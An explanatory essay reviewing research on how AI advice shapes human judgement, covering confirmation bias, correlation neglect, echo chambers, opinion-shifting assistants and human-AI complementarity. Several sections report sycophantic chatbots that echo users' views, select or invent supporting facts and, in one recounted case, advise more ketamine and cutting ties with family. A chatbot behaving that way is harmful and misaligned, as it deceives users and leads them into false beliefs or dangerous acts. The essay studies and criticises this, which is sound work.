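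In the example, if a human colleague could settle every disagreement correctly, Kempt and Nagel's rule of asking only when the AI disagrees would send 38 of the 100 questions to the colleague and leave six errors. With the sycophantic AI, the same rule would send 19 questions and leave 18 errors. Asking about every question would leave no errors but take far more of the colleague's time. The rule is therefore reasonable for an AI that reaches its conclusion without knowing the doctor's, but much less reasonable for a chatbot to which she has just explained her diagnosis.

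There is some evidence that doctors rarely recover from false confirmation, in which an AI agrees with their mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The physicians had made these errors before the AI confirmed them, so the figure doesn't mean that the AI caused them. But counting only the correct diagnoses that the AI overturned would have missed most of the errors.

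Users may prefer advisers that share their mistakes. In an experiment that Rosbach and colleagues mention, people agreed more often with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors were unlike a human's. If so, people will be less likely to accept advice from an AI that could catch the errors they miss.

### Teachers and triage

Neither Shaw and Nave nor the researchers in the mammogram experiment asked participants for an initial answer before showing them the advice, so their results can't separate automation bias from confirmation bias.

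Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both biases in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, which suggests that they were not especially deferential to machines.

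In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice more when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence. It was similarly strong whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with more than 1,300 civil servants. They again found no special deference to the algorithm, but this time no selective adherence either. A scandal had recently broken over Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that it had made officials more alert to discrimination. We can't tell from the study whether any such effect lasted, or whether civil servants would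 have behaved differently from other people without the scandal.

The experiments on automation bias tested only whether people deferred to an algorithm more than to a human expert. They did not test whether people gave enough weight to the other evidence, so someone could defer too much to both and still show no automation bias on this measure.

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, asked mental health professionals and psychology students to assess written cases and decide how to triage the patients, then showed them recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept a recommendation that matched their initial diagnosis and professional intuition. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgement. Bashkirova and Krpan conclude that practitioners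 show confirmation bias rather than unwavering trust in AI.

The result fits confirmation bias, but unbiased people would produce a similar one. Someone who has concluded that a patient has depression will more readily accept advice that agrees than advice that the patient has an anxiety disorder. To show a bias, the researchers would have to show that participants discounted contrary advice more than its accuracy justified. That is hard to judge because the mock system had no track record to compare with theirs. The most sceptical experts might have been the most biased, or they might have known more than the AI.

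### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

Rosbach and colleagues measured the participants' own judgements more carefully. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists and most with at least 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists do this routinely because some molecular tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to give reliable results. They usually estimate by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates vary a good deal.

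At least two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's estimates came from a real cell detector based on the FCOS architecture, and the researchers didn't plant any errors. The detector was trained on breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the images in the experiment but made large errors on many of the rest.

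For half of the images in each round, a ten-second timer counted down at the top of the page, and the image blurred after three-quarters of the time had passed. Participants could still enter an estimate after the timer ran out.

The researchers first looked at cases where the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points and the participant and the AI had erred in the same direction. For each extra point of difference between the participant's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's.

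That slope can't show confirmation bias by itself. Suppose a pathologist always moves 39% of the way from her first estimate to the AI's. She will end up 61% of the initial distance from the AI's estimate, so the slope will be 0.61 even though she treats advice the same way whether or not it agrees with her. Rosbach and colleagues recognise this, so they compared the weights participants gave to their own first estimate and the AI's when the two were close together and when they were far apart.

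| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |

Participants gave the AI's estimate more than twice the weight of their own when it was close to their own wrong estimate, but gave their own slightly more weight when the AI's was further away. They were also more confident when the two estimates were close, although the researchers had selected these cases because the participant and the AI had made similar mistakes.

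This is the pattern that the two biases would produce together, but there are reasons for caution. When two estimates are always close together, a statistical model cannot easily separate their effects on the final answer, so the weights of 0.25 and 0.60 may be imprecise. The two columns also differ in more than the distance of the advice, because the researchers required the AI to be wrong in the same direction as the participant only in the first column. A simpler measure of how far participants moved towards the AI differed much less, at 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice.

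It can also be sensible to discount advice that is far from one's own estimate. If an experienced pathologist sees about 20% tumour cells and the AI reports 70%, she has some evidence that it has misread the image, and this AI did misread many images. Giving less weight to implausible advice is not a bias if the user's own estimate is reasonably good. It becomes a problem when that estimate is badly wrong, because accurate advice will then look implausible.

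Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias, but the slope fell from 0.65 without the timer to 0.56 with it, while average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55. They suggest that automation bias may dominate when time is short, leading people to accept the AI's estimate whether or not it matches their own. This would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based explanation.

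However, the two changes may be the same change measured twice. A pathologist who moved 35% of the way to the AI's estimate without the timer and 44% of the way with it would have slopes of 0.65 and 0.56, even if she treated agreement the same way both times. The lower slope is therefore good evidence that people relied on the AI more when hurried, but weak evidence that they became less biased towards advice they liked.

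*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar experiment with pathology experts. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but did make it more severe, since participants' estimates were further from the truth. Reliance on the AI rose with time pressure and with participants' confidence in their decisions, but more experienced participants seemed to rely on it less.

The link between confidence and reliance on the AI does not fit Rosbach and colleagues' explanation that time pressure makes people less confident and therefore more likely to rely on the AI. In their data, average confidence was almost the same without the timer (3.65) as with it (3.63). Participants rated their confidence after seeing the AI's estimate, so those who relied on it may have been confident because it had agreed with them.

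### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a user with neither bias can be misled by agreement if she misjudges where it came from. If two newspapers took the same story from one press agency, they count as one source. Treating sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence is called correlation neglect. In experiments by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, people often made this mistake when they combined information from several sources.

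Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a medical example to show how much independence matters. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect it in 70% of people who have it and wrongly flag it in 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it using independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

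Suppose instead that the AI summarises the doctor's own notes and always flags the patients she flags. The chance that the patient has the disease remains 6.5% after the AI agrees, because the AI would have agreed whether or not the patient had the disease. If she believed the AI had reached its conclusion independently, she would put the chance at 83.1% and might start treatment. Like the users in Batista and Griffiths's model, she would be wrong only about where the evidence came from.

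Amin and colleagues describe the effect of consulting an AI as the difference between two quantities:

benefit of the AI = marginal value of its information − penalty for misusing it

The marginal value is how much a perfect reasoner would gain by adding the AI's information to what the user already knows. It can't be negative, because a perfect reasoner can ignore advice. The penalty is how far the user's decisions depart, on average, from the perfect reasoner's. The AI harms the user if the penalty is larger than the marginal value. A very accurate AI can still have a low marginal value, because the user may already know most of the information it provides.

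This split holds however the user misuses advice, provided the researcher measures errors in certain standard ways, such as by squaring them. To work out when the penalty is the larger part, Amin and colleagues assume that the user's only mistake is correlation neglect.

### The shop owner's forty facts

The model describes the quality of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the average squared error of an estimate based on that evidence alone. It uses three precisions:

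- τ0 is the precision of the prior, meaning what anyone could say before looking at the particular case.
- τH is the precision of the user's own evidence.
- τA is the precision of the AI's evidence.

Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's information that the user already has. If the AI bases its estimate on ten facts and the user knows nine of them, λ is 0.9.

Suppose the shop owner wants to predict the second shop's takings in its first year. Takings at comparable shops typically differ from the average by £50,000, so if we measure errors in units of £50,000, the prior has a precision of 1. She also knows 40 facts about the street, the rent and her customers. If each adds 0.1 to the precision of her estimate, τH is 4. Working alone, she has an average squared error of

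1 / (τ0 + τH) = 1 / 5 = 0.20

The square root of this is about 0.45 units, so her typical error is about £22,400.

She types nine of her facts into a chatbot, which adds one fact of its own and gives her an estimate based on all ten. Its precision τA is 1. She treats the estimate as an independent opinion and averages the prior, her own evidence and the AI's in proportion to their precisions. Let T stand for τ0 + τH + τA. If the evidence really were independent, her average squared error would be 1/T. But her evidence and the AI's share nine facts, so when those facts mislead her they also mislead the AI. This adds 2λτA/T², and her actual error is

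(T + 2λτA) / T²

The extra term, 2λτA/T², comes from squaring a sum. It is twice the product of the weight on her own evidence (τH/T), the weight on the AI's evidence (τA/T) and the covariance of their errors, which is λ/τH in the model.

Here T is 6, so her error is (6 + 1.8) / 36 = 0.217. She would have done slightly better without the chatbot, but she believes her error has fallen to 1/6, or 0.167, because she counted 50 facts when she and the chatbot have only 41 between them.

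Her typical error has risen from about £22,400 to £23,300, but she believes it has fallen to £20,400. Her false confidence is a bigger problem than the small loss of accuracy, because it might lead her to borrow more or keep less in reserve.

A perfect reasoner who saw the same two estimates and knew about the overlap would have an error of 0.1995. The chatbot's information could therefore reduce her error by only 0.0005. Misusing it adds 0.0172, so her error rises by 0.0167 overall.

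The chatbot could have helped her more by telling her the one new fact instead of blending it with nine old ones. She would then have had 41 facts and an error of 1 / 5.1, or 0.196. Amin and colleagues similarly suggest that developers train AI systems to predict what people miss rather than what they already know.

If she had typed in all ten of the facts behind the chatbot's estimate, the overlap would be 1. Her error would be 8/36, or 0.222, and a perfect reasoner would have gained nothing. Many people probably come close to this when they describe their situation at length and ask the model to assess it. The extra detail makes the reply more relevant to them but less of a second opinion.

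A real chatbot is somewhat more useful than this, because it can bring in general knowledge and may notice things in the owner's facts that she has missed. In the model, everyone draws the right conclusion from every fact they have. But if the owner gave a chatbot only her budget, it might still find that she had left out the employer's share of pension contributions, which would be news to her even though the chatbot had no new facts about her shop.

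### When overlap does harm

The AI makes the owner's predictions worse when (T + 2λτA) / T² is greater than 1 / (τ0 + τH). Multiplying out and simplifying gives

λ > 1/2 + τA / (2(τ0 + τH))

Amin and colleagues write the same condition in terms of the AI's precision, τA. When the overlap, λ, is above one half, the AI helps only if τA is greater than (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1). When the overlap is below one half, an AI of any quality helps even a user who completely ignores the overlap. In the owner's case, the AI starts to do harm when the overlap exceeds 0.6.

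A more precise AI can still help her when there is more overlap, but at some point it predicts better alone than she does with its help. With her precisions of 1 and 4, the thresholds are as follows.

| Overlap | AI helps her if its precision is above | AI alone does better than she does with it above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 9.3 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 |

Complementarity, in which she and the AI together do better than either alone, is possible only between the two thresholds. At an overlap of 0.9 there is no gap between the thresholds, so if the AI is good enough to help her, she would do better to adopt its estimate outright.

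Amin and colleagues conclude that AI will eventually do better alone than with a person's help if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. In their model, a perfect reasoner would prevent this because she could always add something to the AI's estimate. The conclusion therefore applies to people who keep making the same mistake, and training or better design could delay the point at which AI does better alone. It also applies only where an AI could take over the decision, so it is of little use to someone who has to run the shop herself.

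Amin and colleagues argue that overlap should stay roughly the same in any one field as models improve, even though a better model knows more that its user doesn't. If a new model draws more facts from the same pool as the old one, and the user already knows 70% of that pool, about 70% of the additional facts will be familiar to her. Overlap falls when the AI gets access to a different pool. A chatbot that can look up planning applications for the owner's street is more likely to tell her something new than a cleverer chatbot that sees only her messages.

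### Radiologists who made both mistakes

Amin and colleagues took the idea of correlation neglect partly from a 2023 working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, which describes an experiment with professional radiologists. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw background information about the patient. The background information improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently help and made some diagnoses worse.

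Agarwal and his co-authors compared the radiologists with a perfect reasoner and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they did not account for how the AI's predictions and their own judgements were related. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

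These mistakes can partly cancel out. Suppose the shop owner again ignores the overlap but treats the chatbot's estimate as only half as precise as it is. With an overlap of 0.9, her error would be 0.203 instead of 0.217, so her distrust would prevent most of the harm from ignoring the overlap. With no overlap, the same distrust would raise her error from 0.167 to 0.174, because she would give good information too little weight.

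Telling people to trust AI more could therefore make their decisions worse, even if they currently trust it less than its accuracy warrants. Persuading the radiologists that the AI was accurate might stop them from underusing it but leave them double-counting the evidence they shared with it. Teaching them only that their evidence overlapped with the AI's could also backfire if they then ignored the AI when it had information they lacked.

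### An honest adviser of known quality

In the model, the AI reports what its evidence shows, regardless of what the user believes. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't do this. In the extreme case, the owner tells it her estimate and it repeats that figure as though it had worked it out itself. If she treats this as an independent estimate with a precision of 1, her error is 0.201, almost the same as before she asked. But she believes it is 0.167, the error she would have had if the chatbot had given her an honest estimate based on ten facts she didn't have.

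So an echo barely changes her prediction. She mainly misses out on the improvement she thinks she has received, which makes the echo hard to detect from her decisions alone.

The model also assumes that the user knows how precise her own evidence and the AI's are, which real users often don't. Shaw and Nave's participants were almost as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, and the owner has no record of the chatbot's past forecasts for shops like hers. Someone who overestimates the AI's precision will suffer more from overlap than the formula implies, and someone who underestimates it may suffer less. Amin and colleagues propose extending the model to cover overconfidence, algorithm aversion, and people who gradually learn how much the AI's information overlaps with their own.

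The paper is purely theoretical and calls for research measuring overlap in real settings such as medical diagnosis. Measuring it would be harder for chatbot conversations than for X-rays, because the overlap changes with every message. The owner could begin with a question that reveals nothing about her plan and get a reply made up mostly of things she hadn't told the chatbot. Twenty minutes later, after she has explained everything, its replies may contain little more than her own forty facts.

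## Echo chambers of one person and of many

Once the owner has told a chatbot all forty of her facts, she can talk to it for another hour and hear very little from anyone else. People often call this an echo chamber, a setting where a person hears her own beliefs repeated and reinforced, and opposing voices are absent or distrusted. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) that not hearing other voices and distrusting them are different problems that need different remedies.

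### Missing voices and distrusted voices

People in an epistemic bubble don't hear relevant voices because those voices have been left out, perhaps by accident, while people in an echo chamber, in Nguyen's narrower sense, have learned to distrust them. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* quotes his definition of a bubble as having "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". Every conversation leaves something out, so an omission creates a bubble only if it makes the coverage inadequate. A chatbot that drafts a notice about opening hours without mentioning the risks of expansion, for example, hasn't put anyone in a bubble.

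A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble that software creates by choosing what to show each user. Eli Pariser coined the term when search engines and social networks began to personalise their results. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) notes that other researchers have argued that people avoid opposing views less than he feared.

Showing people evidence they have missed can burst a bubble. But according to Nguyen, it may reinforce an echo chamber, because people who distrust a source can treat its objections as further proof of its hostility.

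Nguyen's distinction was about groups, but it also applies to one person's chat with a chatbot, because the chatbot passes on or leaves out what other people know. Suppose that after twenty exchanges the owner and the chatbot are discussing shop signs, and neither has brought up how often second shops fail. She is in an epistemic bubble, although nobody meant to put her there. If the chatbot also chose its material to suit what it had stored about her from earlier conversations, she would be in a filter bubble.

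Suppose she mentions that her accountant is against the plan, and the chatbot replies that accountants are trained to see only risk. If she believes this, she has taken a step towards an echo chamber. She can test herself by rereading the accountant's figures. If they change her mind, she was only in a bubble. If she starts explaining why an accountant would object before she has looked at the figures, she is in something closer to an echo chamber.

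Pollock notes in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* that an echo chamber can contain dissenting opinions. A chatbot could list every objection to the owner's plan and say that only timid people raise them. That conversation would look balanced to someone who counted the arguments on each side, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

### Searching by conversation

Sharma, Liao and Xiao tested whether people look for information more one-sidedly with a chatbot than with a search engine. In their first experiment, 115 Americans researched a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. Some used a search engine that listed articles. Others asked GPT-4, which answered from the same balanced collection of 47 documents, with or without references.

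The researchers subtracted the share of each person's queries that leaned against their existing view from the share that leaned towards it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with GPT-4 and 16.2 with GPT-4 and references. Participants made only three or four queries each, so the gap between the search engine and either version of GPT-4 is about half a query per person.

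Participants' attitudes and essays became no more one-sided with GPT-4 than with the search engine, apparently because the balanced replies offset the slanted questions. However, when participants later read two new articles, one from each side, those who had used GPT-4 favoured the article on their own side more strongly. Agreement with the two articles differed by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after web search and by 1.8 to 1.9 points after GPT-4. This result is hard to interpret because each group had only about 40 people and nobody had rated such articles beforehand.

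The second experiment added versions of GPT-4 that leaned towards or against each participant's view. The researchers recruited 148 new people to use these and compared them with the 75 who had used the neutral versions in the first experiment.

| System | Lean of queries towards own view | Lean of essay towards own view | Attitude change towards own side (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.5% | 35.4% | 0.03 |
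| Neutral GPT-4 | 15.6% | 34.8% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 that agreed | 42.9% | 51.7% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 that disagreed | 12.3% | 15.6% | 0.08 |

This time both attitudes and essays shifted somewhat. The essays differed clearly between people whose GPT-4 agreed with them and people whose GPT-4 disagreed, but the differences from the neutral version fell just short of statistical significance. The change in attitude was small and also fell just short of significance. Participants noticed that the disagreeing version was against them, but they did not rate the agreeing version as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

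The queries changed the most, and each one shapes the next reply. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", before asking for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. After an agreeable reply, people seem more likely to ask a question that leans the same way, and the answer may then lean further.

### How a small bias grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a feedback loop in the laboratory, using an image classifier instead of a chatbot. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the set looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants said "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained the classifier on these judgements, and it then classified 65% of sets as more sad.

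An extreme case shows why the classifier exaggerated the bias in its training labels. Glickman and Sharot also trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". Because the faces gave no clue to the label, the classifier could do no better than label every face "sad", which would be right 53% of the time, and it did so. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, it didn't exaggerate the bias at all. People's judgements were noisy enough to produce a result in between.

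Another 50 people did the task with the classifier. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and decided whether to change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they said "sad" 49.9% of the time. The share of "sad" among their initial answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials with it to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's response to the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

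People who saw other people's judgements instead showed no such increase, partly because those judgements were less biased and partly because they were labelled as human. When the researchers presented the classifier as a person, participants' bias grew less, reaching 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human judgements as an AI's, bias grew to 54.6%, although human judgements labelled as human had no clear effect.

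The loop can also improve judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points increased their average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by the researchers' measures both had influenced them equally.

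The people who learned from the face classifier had not trained it, so none of them was hearing her own opinion repeated. They also had no reason to care whether a set of faces was sad. Still, the experiment raises a problem for someone who consults the same model every day. The weight-on-advice measure assumes that a person's first estimate is her own, but after a year of using a chatbot, that estimate may already contain the chatbot's biases.

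### A perfect reasoner who becomes certain and wrong

Some people have come to believe extraordinary things during long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness. He began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025, and within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

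Chandra and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask whether sycophancy could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In the model, a user wants to answer a yes-or-no question. In each round she states an opinion, giving each answer with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts and reports on one. When replying impartially, it picks the fact at random, while when replying sycophantically, it reports whatever will most support the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

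In the simulations, a fact supports the right answer with probability 3/5 and the wrong one with probability 2/5. Each fact therefore multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. The user starts with even odds. To become 99% sure of the wrong answer, which means odds of 99 to 1, she has to hear 12 more facts for it than against it, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became certain of the wrong answer within 100 rounds. It happened more often as the share of sycophantic replies rose, and the increase was significant even when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became certain of the wrong answer, because the chatbot supported whichever opinion they stated first.

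Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts helped but did not solve the problem. A short calculation shows why. Suppose every fact the chatbot reports is true, but it always picks the one she will like better. If she states the wrong answer, she hears support for it unless both facts favour the right one, so the probability is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she states the right answer, she hears support for the wrong one only if both facts favour it, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. Let b be her belief in the wrong answer. The chance that the next fact supports it is

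0.64b + 0.16(1 − b) = 0.16 + 0.48b

This is more than one half once b is above about 0.71. If she starts from even odds, three more facts for the wrong answer than against it would raise her belief in it to 77%. The next fact is then more likely to mislead her further than to correct her, even though everything the chatbot tells her is true.

Chandra and colleagues also tried warning users, who then knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but had to work out from the conversation how often it was being sycophantic. Far fewer users became certain of the wrong answer, but moderate sycophancy still misled some of them. Heavy sycophancy was easier to detect, so warned users learned to ignore it. A chatbot that selected true facts misled warned users more often than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to notice.

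The researchers argue that real people could resist no better than the ideal reasoner. But this reasoner takes in every reply and hears nothing else for 100 rounds, so a person who is stubborn, or who talks to someone else partway through, could be safer.

The starting belief matters too. Someone who initially gives an idea one chance in a thousand would need to hear 29 more facts for it than against it, instead of the 12 needed by someone who starts out evenly divided. Hardly anyone is evenly divided on whether the universe is false, so the simulations may fit the owner's question about her shop better than the delusions that inspired them.

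It's also unclear how sycophantic the simulated chatbot should be. Chandra and colleagues cite a rate of 50% to 70% from the tests by Fanous and colleagues, but the models in those tests switched from right answers to wrong ones far less often.

### How often it happens

Published cases can't show how common these conversations are, because nobody reports the uneventful ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for such harmful conversations in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60% were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how likely the rest were to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

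About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted view. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

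The researchers looked more closely at the conversations that could distort beliefs and found that Claude had most often validated what the user already thought, and had rarely invented things outright. Most of these conversations became more distorted as they went on, with users building on each confirmation and seldom testing it. This pattern resembles Chandra and colleagues' model, particularly the version in which the chatbot selects true facts.

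Some of the conversations also resembled an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. Users described plots involving relatives, colleagues or government agencies, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof. A relative who doubted the story could then seem part of the plot.

These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people were affected. If the severe cases were spread evenly among users who each had 500 conversations a year, about a third of users would have at least one. If the same few people had most of them, the share would be far smaller. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it examined each conversation separately. It may also have missed people who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it to Claude again.

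The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, used the company's own model to produce the ratings. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so this is a fairly loose test. An owner who became slightly too sure of a plausible plan would not count as a severe case, although this problem is probably much more common than delusion.

### When everyone asks the same model

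A sycophantic chatbot tells different users different things. Suppose a shop owner thinks her shop has a 70% chance of succeeding, and a rival thinks his own plan has a 30% chance. If a chatbot repeats each view back, they might move further apart, to 80% and 20%. If it gives them both the same opinion of new shops, they might converge towards that opinion, to 55% and 45%.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that access to AI ideas made people's stories more alike. In their experiment, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

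Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed, by 9.0%. Writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

However, stories by writers with access to GPT-4 were more like one another. The researchers measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised this similarity by about 11% of the range found among people writing alone, and access to five raised it by about 9%, so extra ideas from the same model did little to restore variety.

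The increase is modest, and readers of a single story lose nothing by it, but it could matter more to shopkeepers. If ten owners in one town ask the same model what to do with an empty shop, each may get a better idea than she would have had alone, but several may open similar cafés. No owner could tell from her own conversation that others were getting similar ideas. Two owners who compared the advice they got might even treat their agreement as independent support, an error called correlation neglect.

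Opinions can converge too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, from the generation of models around GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, those people were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting the assistant's side as people who wrote without one. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

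*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* similarly reports that a biased autocomplete tool moved people's attitudes towards its position in two experiments with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the effect extends to questions people care about.

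*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People writing with an opinionated assistant spent less effort on recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the assistant's. A writer can reject individual suggestions and still end up discussing the assistant's topics.

AI can influence people who don't use it themselves. In Glickman and Sharot's last experiment, participants looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. When asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, participants picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

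In all of these opinion experiments, the researchers chose or knew the direction of the bias. The results therefore show that a shared model can move many people the same way, but not that today's chatbots do so on any given issue. A chatbot could also cause both problems at once, for example by telling ten owners that their different plans are sound and giving all ten the same advice on how to carry them out.

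### Breaking the circle

AI's ability to change minds can also weaken false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo had reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. More than 2,000 Americans each described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. Those in the main condition then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

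In follow-up experiments by members of the same team, the effect depended on the model's use of facts and evidence. The effect was about as strong when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

These results are surprising if conspiracy believers live in echo chambers, because Nguyen's account suggests that contrary evidence might strengthen their belief. Perhaps many of them were only in bubbles, where nobody had answered their particular reasons in detail. Or perhaps they had learned to distrust journalists and officials but not chatbots. In either case, the conversation exposed them to arguments from outside their circle.

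But the researchers had told GPT-4 Turbo to disagree. Torres's chatbot had no such instruction, and the assistants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment shifted people's views towards whichever side the researchers had chosen. A model can supply the missing evidence, but a user who is already convinced has little reason to ask for it.

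## Whether AI advice makes decisions better or worse

With AI advice, people can make better decisions than they would alone but worse ones than if they had simply copied the AI's answers. Both findings can come from the same experiment, though accounts often mention only one. Whether AI advice seems to help therefore depends partly on what the researchers compared.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can compare a person using an AI with a person working alone, with the AI working alone, or with whichever of the two does better. The first comparison shows whether the AI helps the person, and researchers call any gain augmentation. The second shows whether the person's involvement improves on the AI's answers. The third tests for complementarity, which many papers call synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

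*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which these comparisons had different results. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews and classify images of birds, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
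| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy on the reviews by 14 percentage points, but they would have gained 18 by copying its answers. It raised their accuracy on the birds by only 9 points, but people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. If we compared only people's accuracy with and without the AI, the reviews would look like the bigger success.

The comparison that matters depends on who is asking. The shop owner will decide about the second shop herself, so she mainly needs to know whether a chatbot would improve her decision. A bank that could let software approve loans without staff needs to know whether involving staff leads to better decisions.

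Complementarity is a strict test, partly because nobody may know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair. Even if the person and the AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in a given experiment, and the pair has to beat that higher score.

### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI rather than chatbots. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, the researchers converted their 370 results to a common scale called Hedges' g, which is roughly

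g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The effect size g gives differences in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23), so there was no complementarity.

The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. People gained more from using an AI when it was better than they were (g = 0.74), but the pair then did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). When people were better, the pair usually outperformed both the person and the AI working alone (g = 0.46). A reader could conclude that people should work with AIs that are better than they are if the aim is to improve on what people do alone, or with AIs that are worse if the aim is to outperform both.

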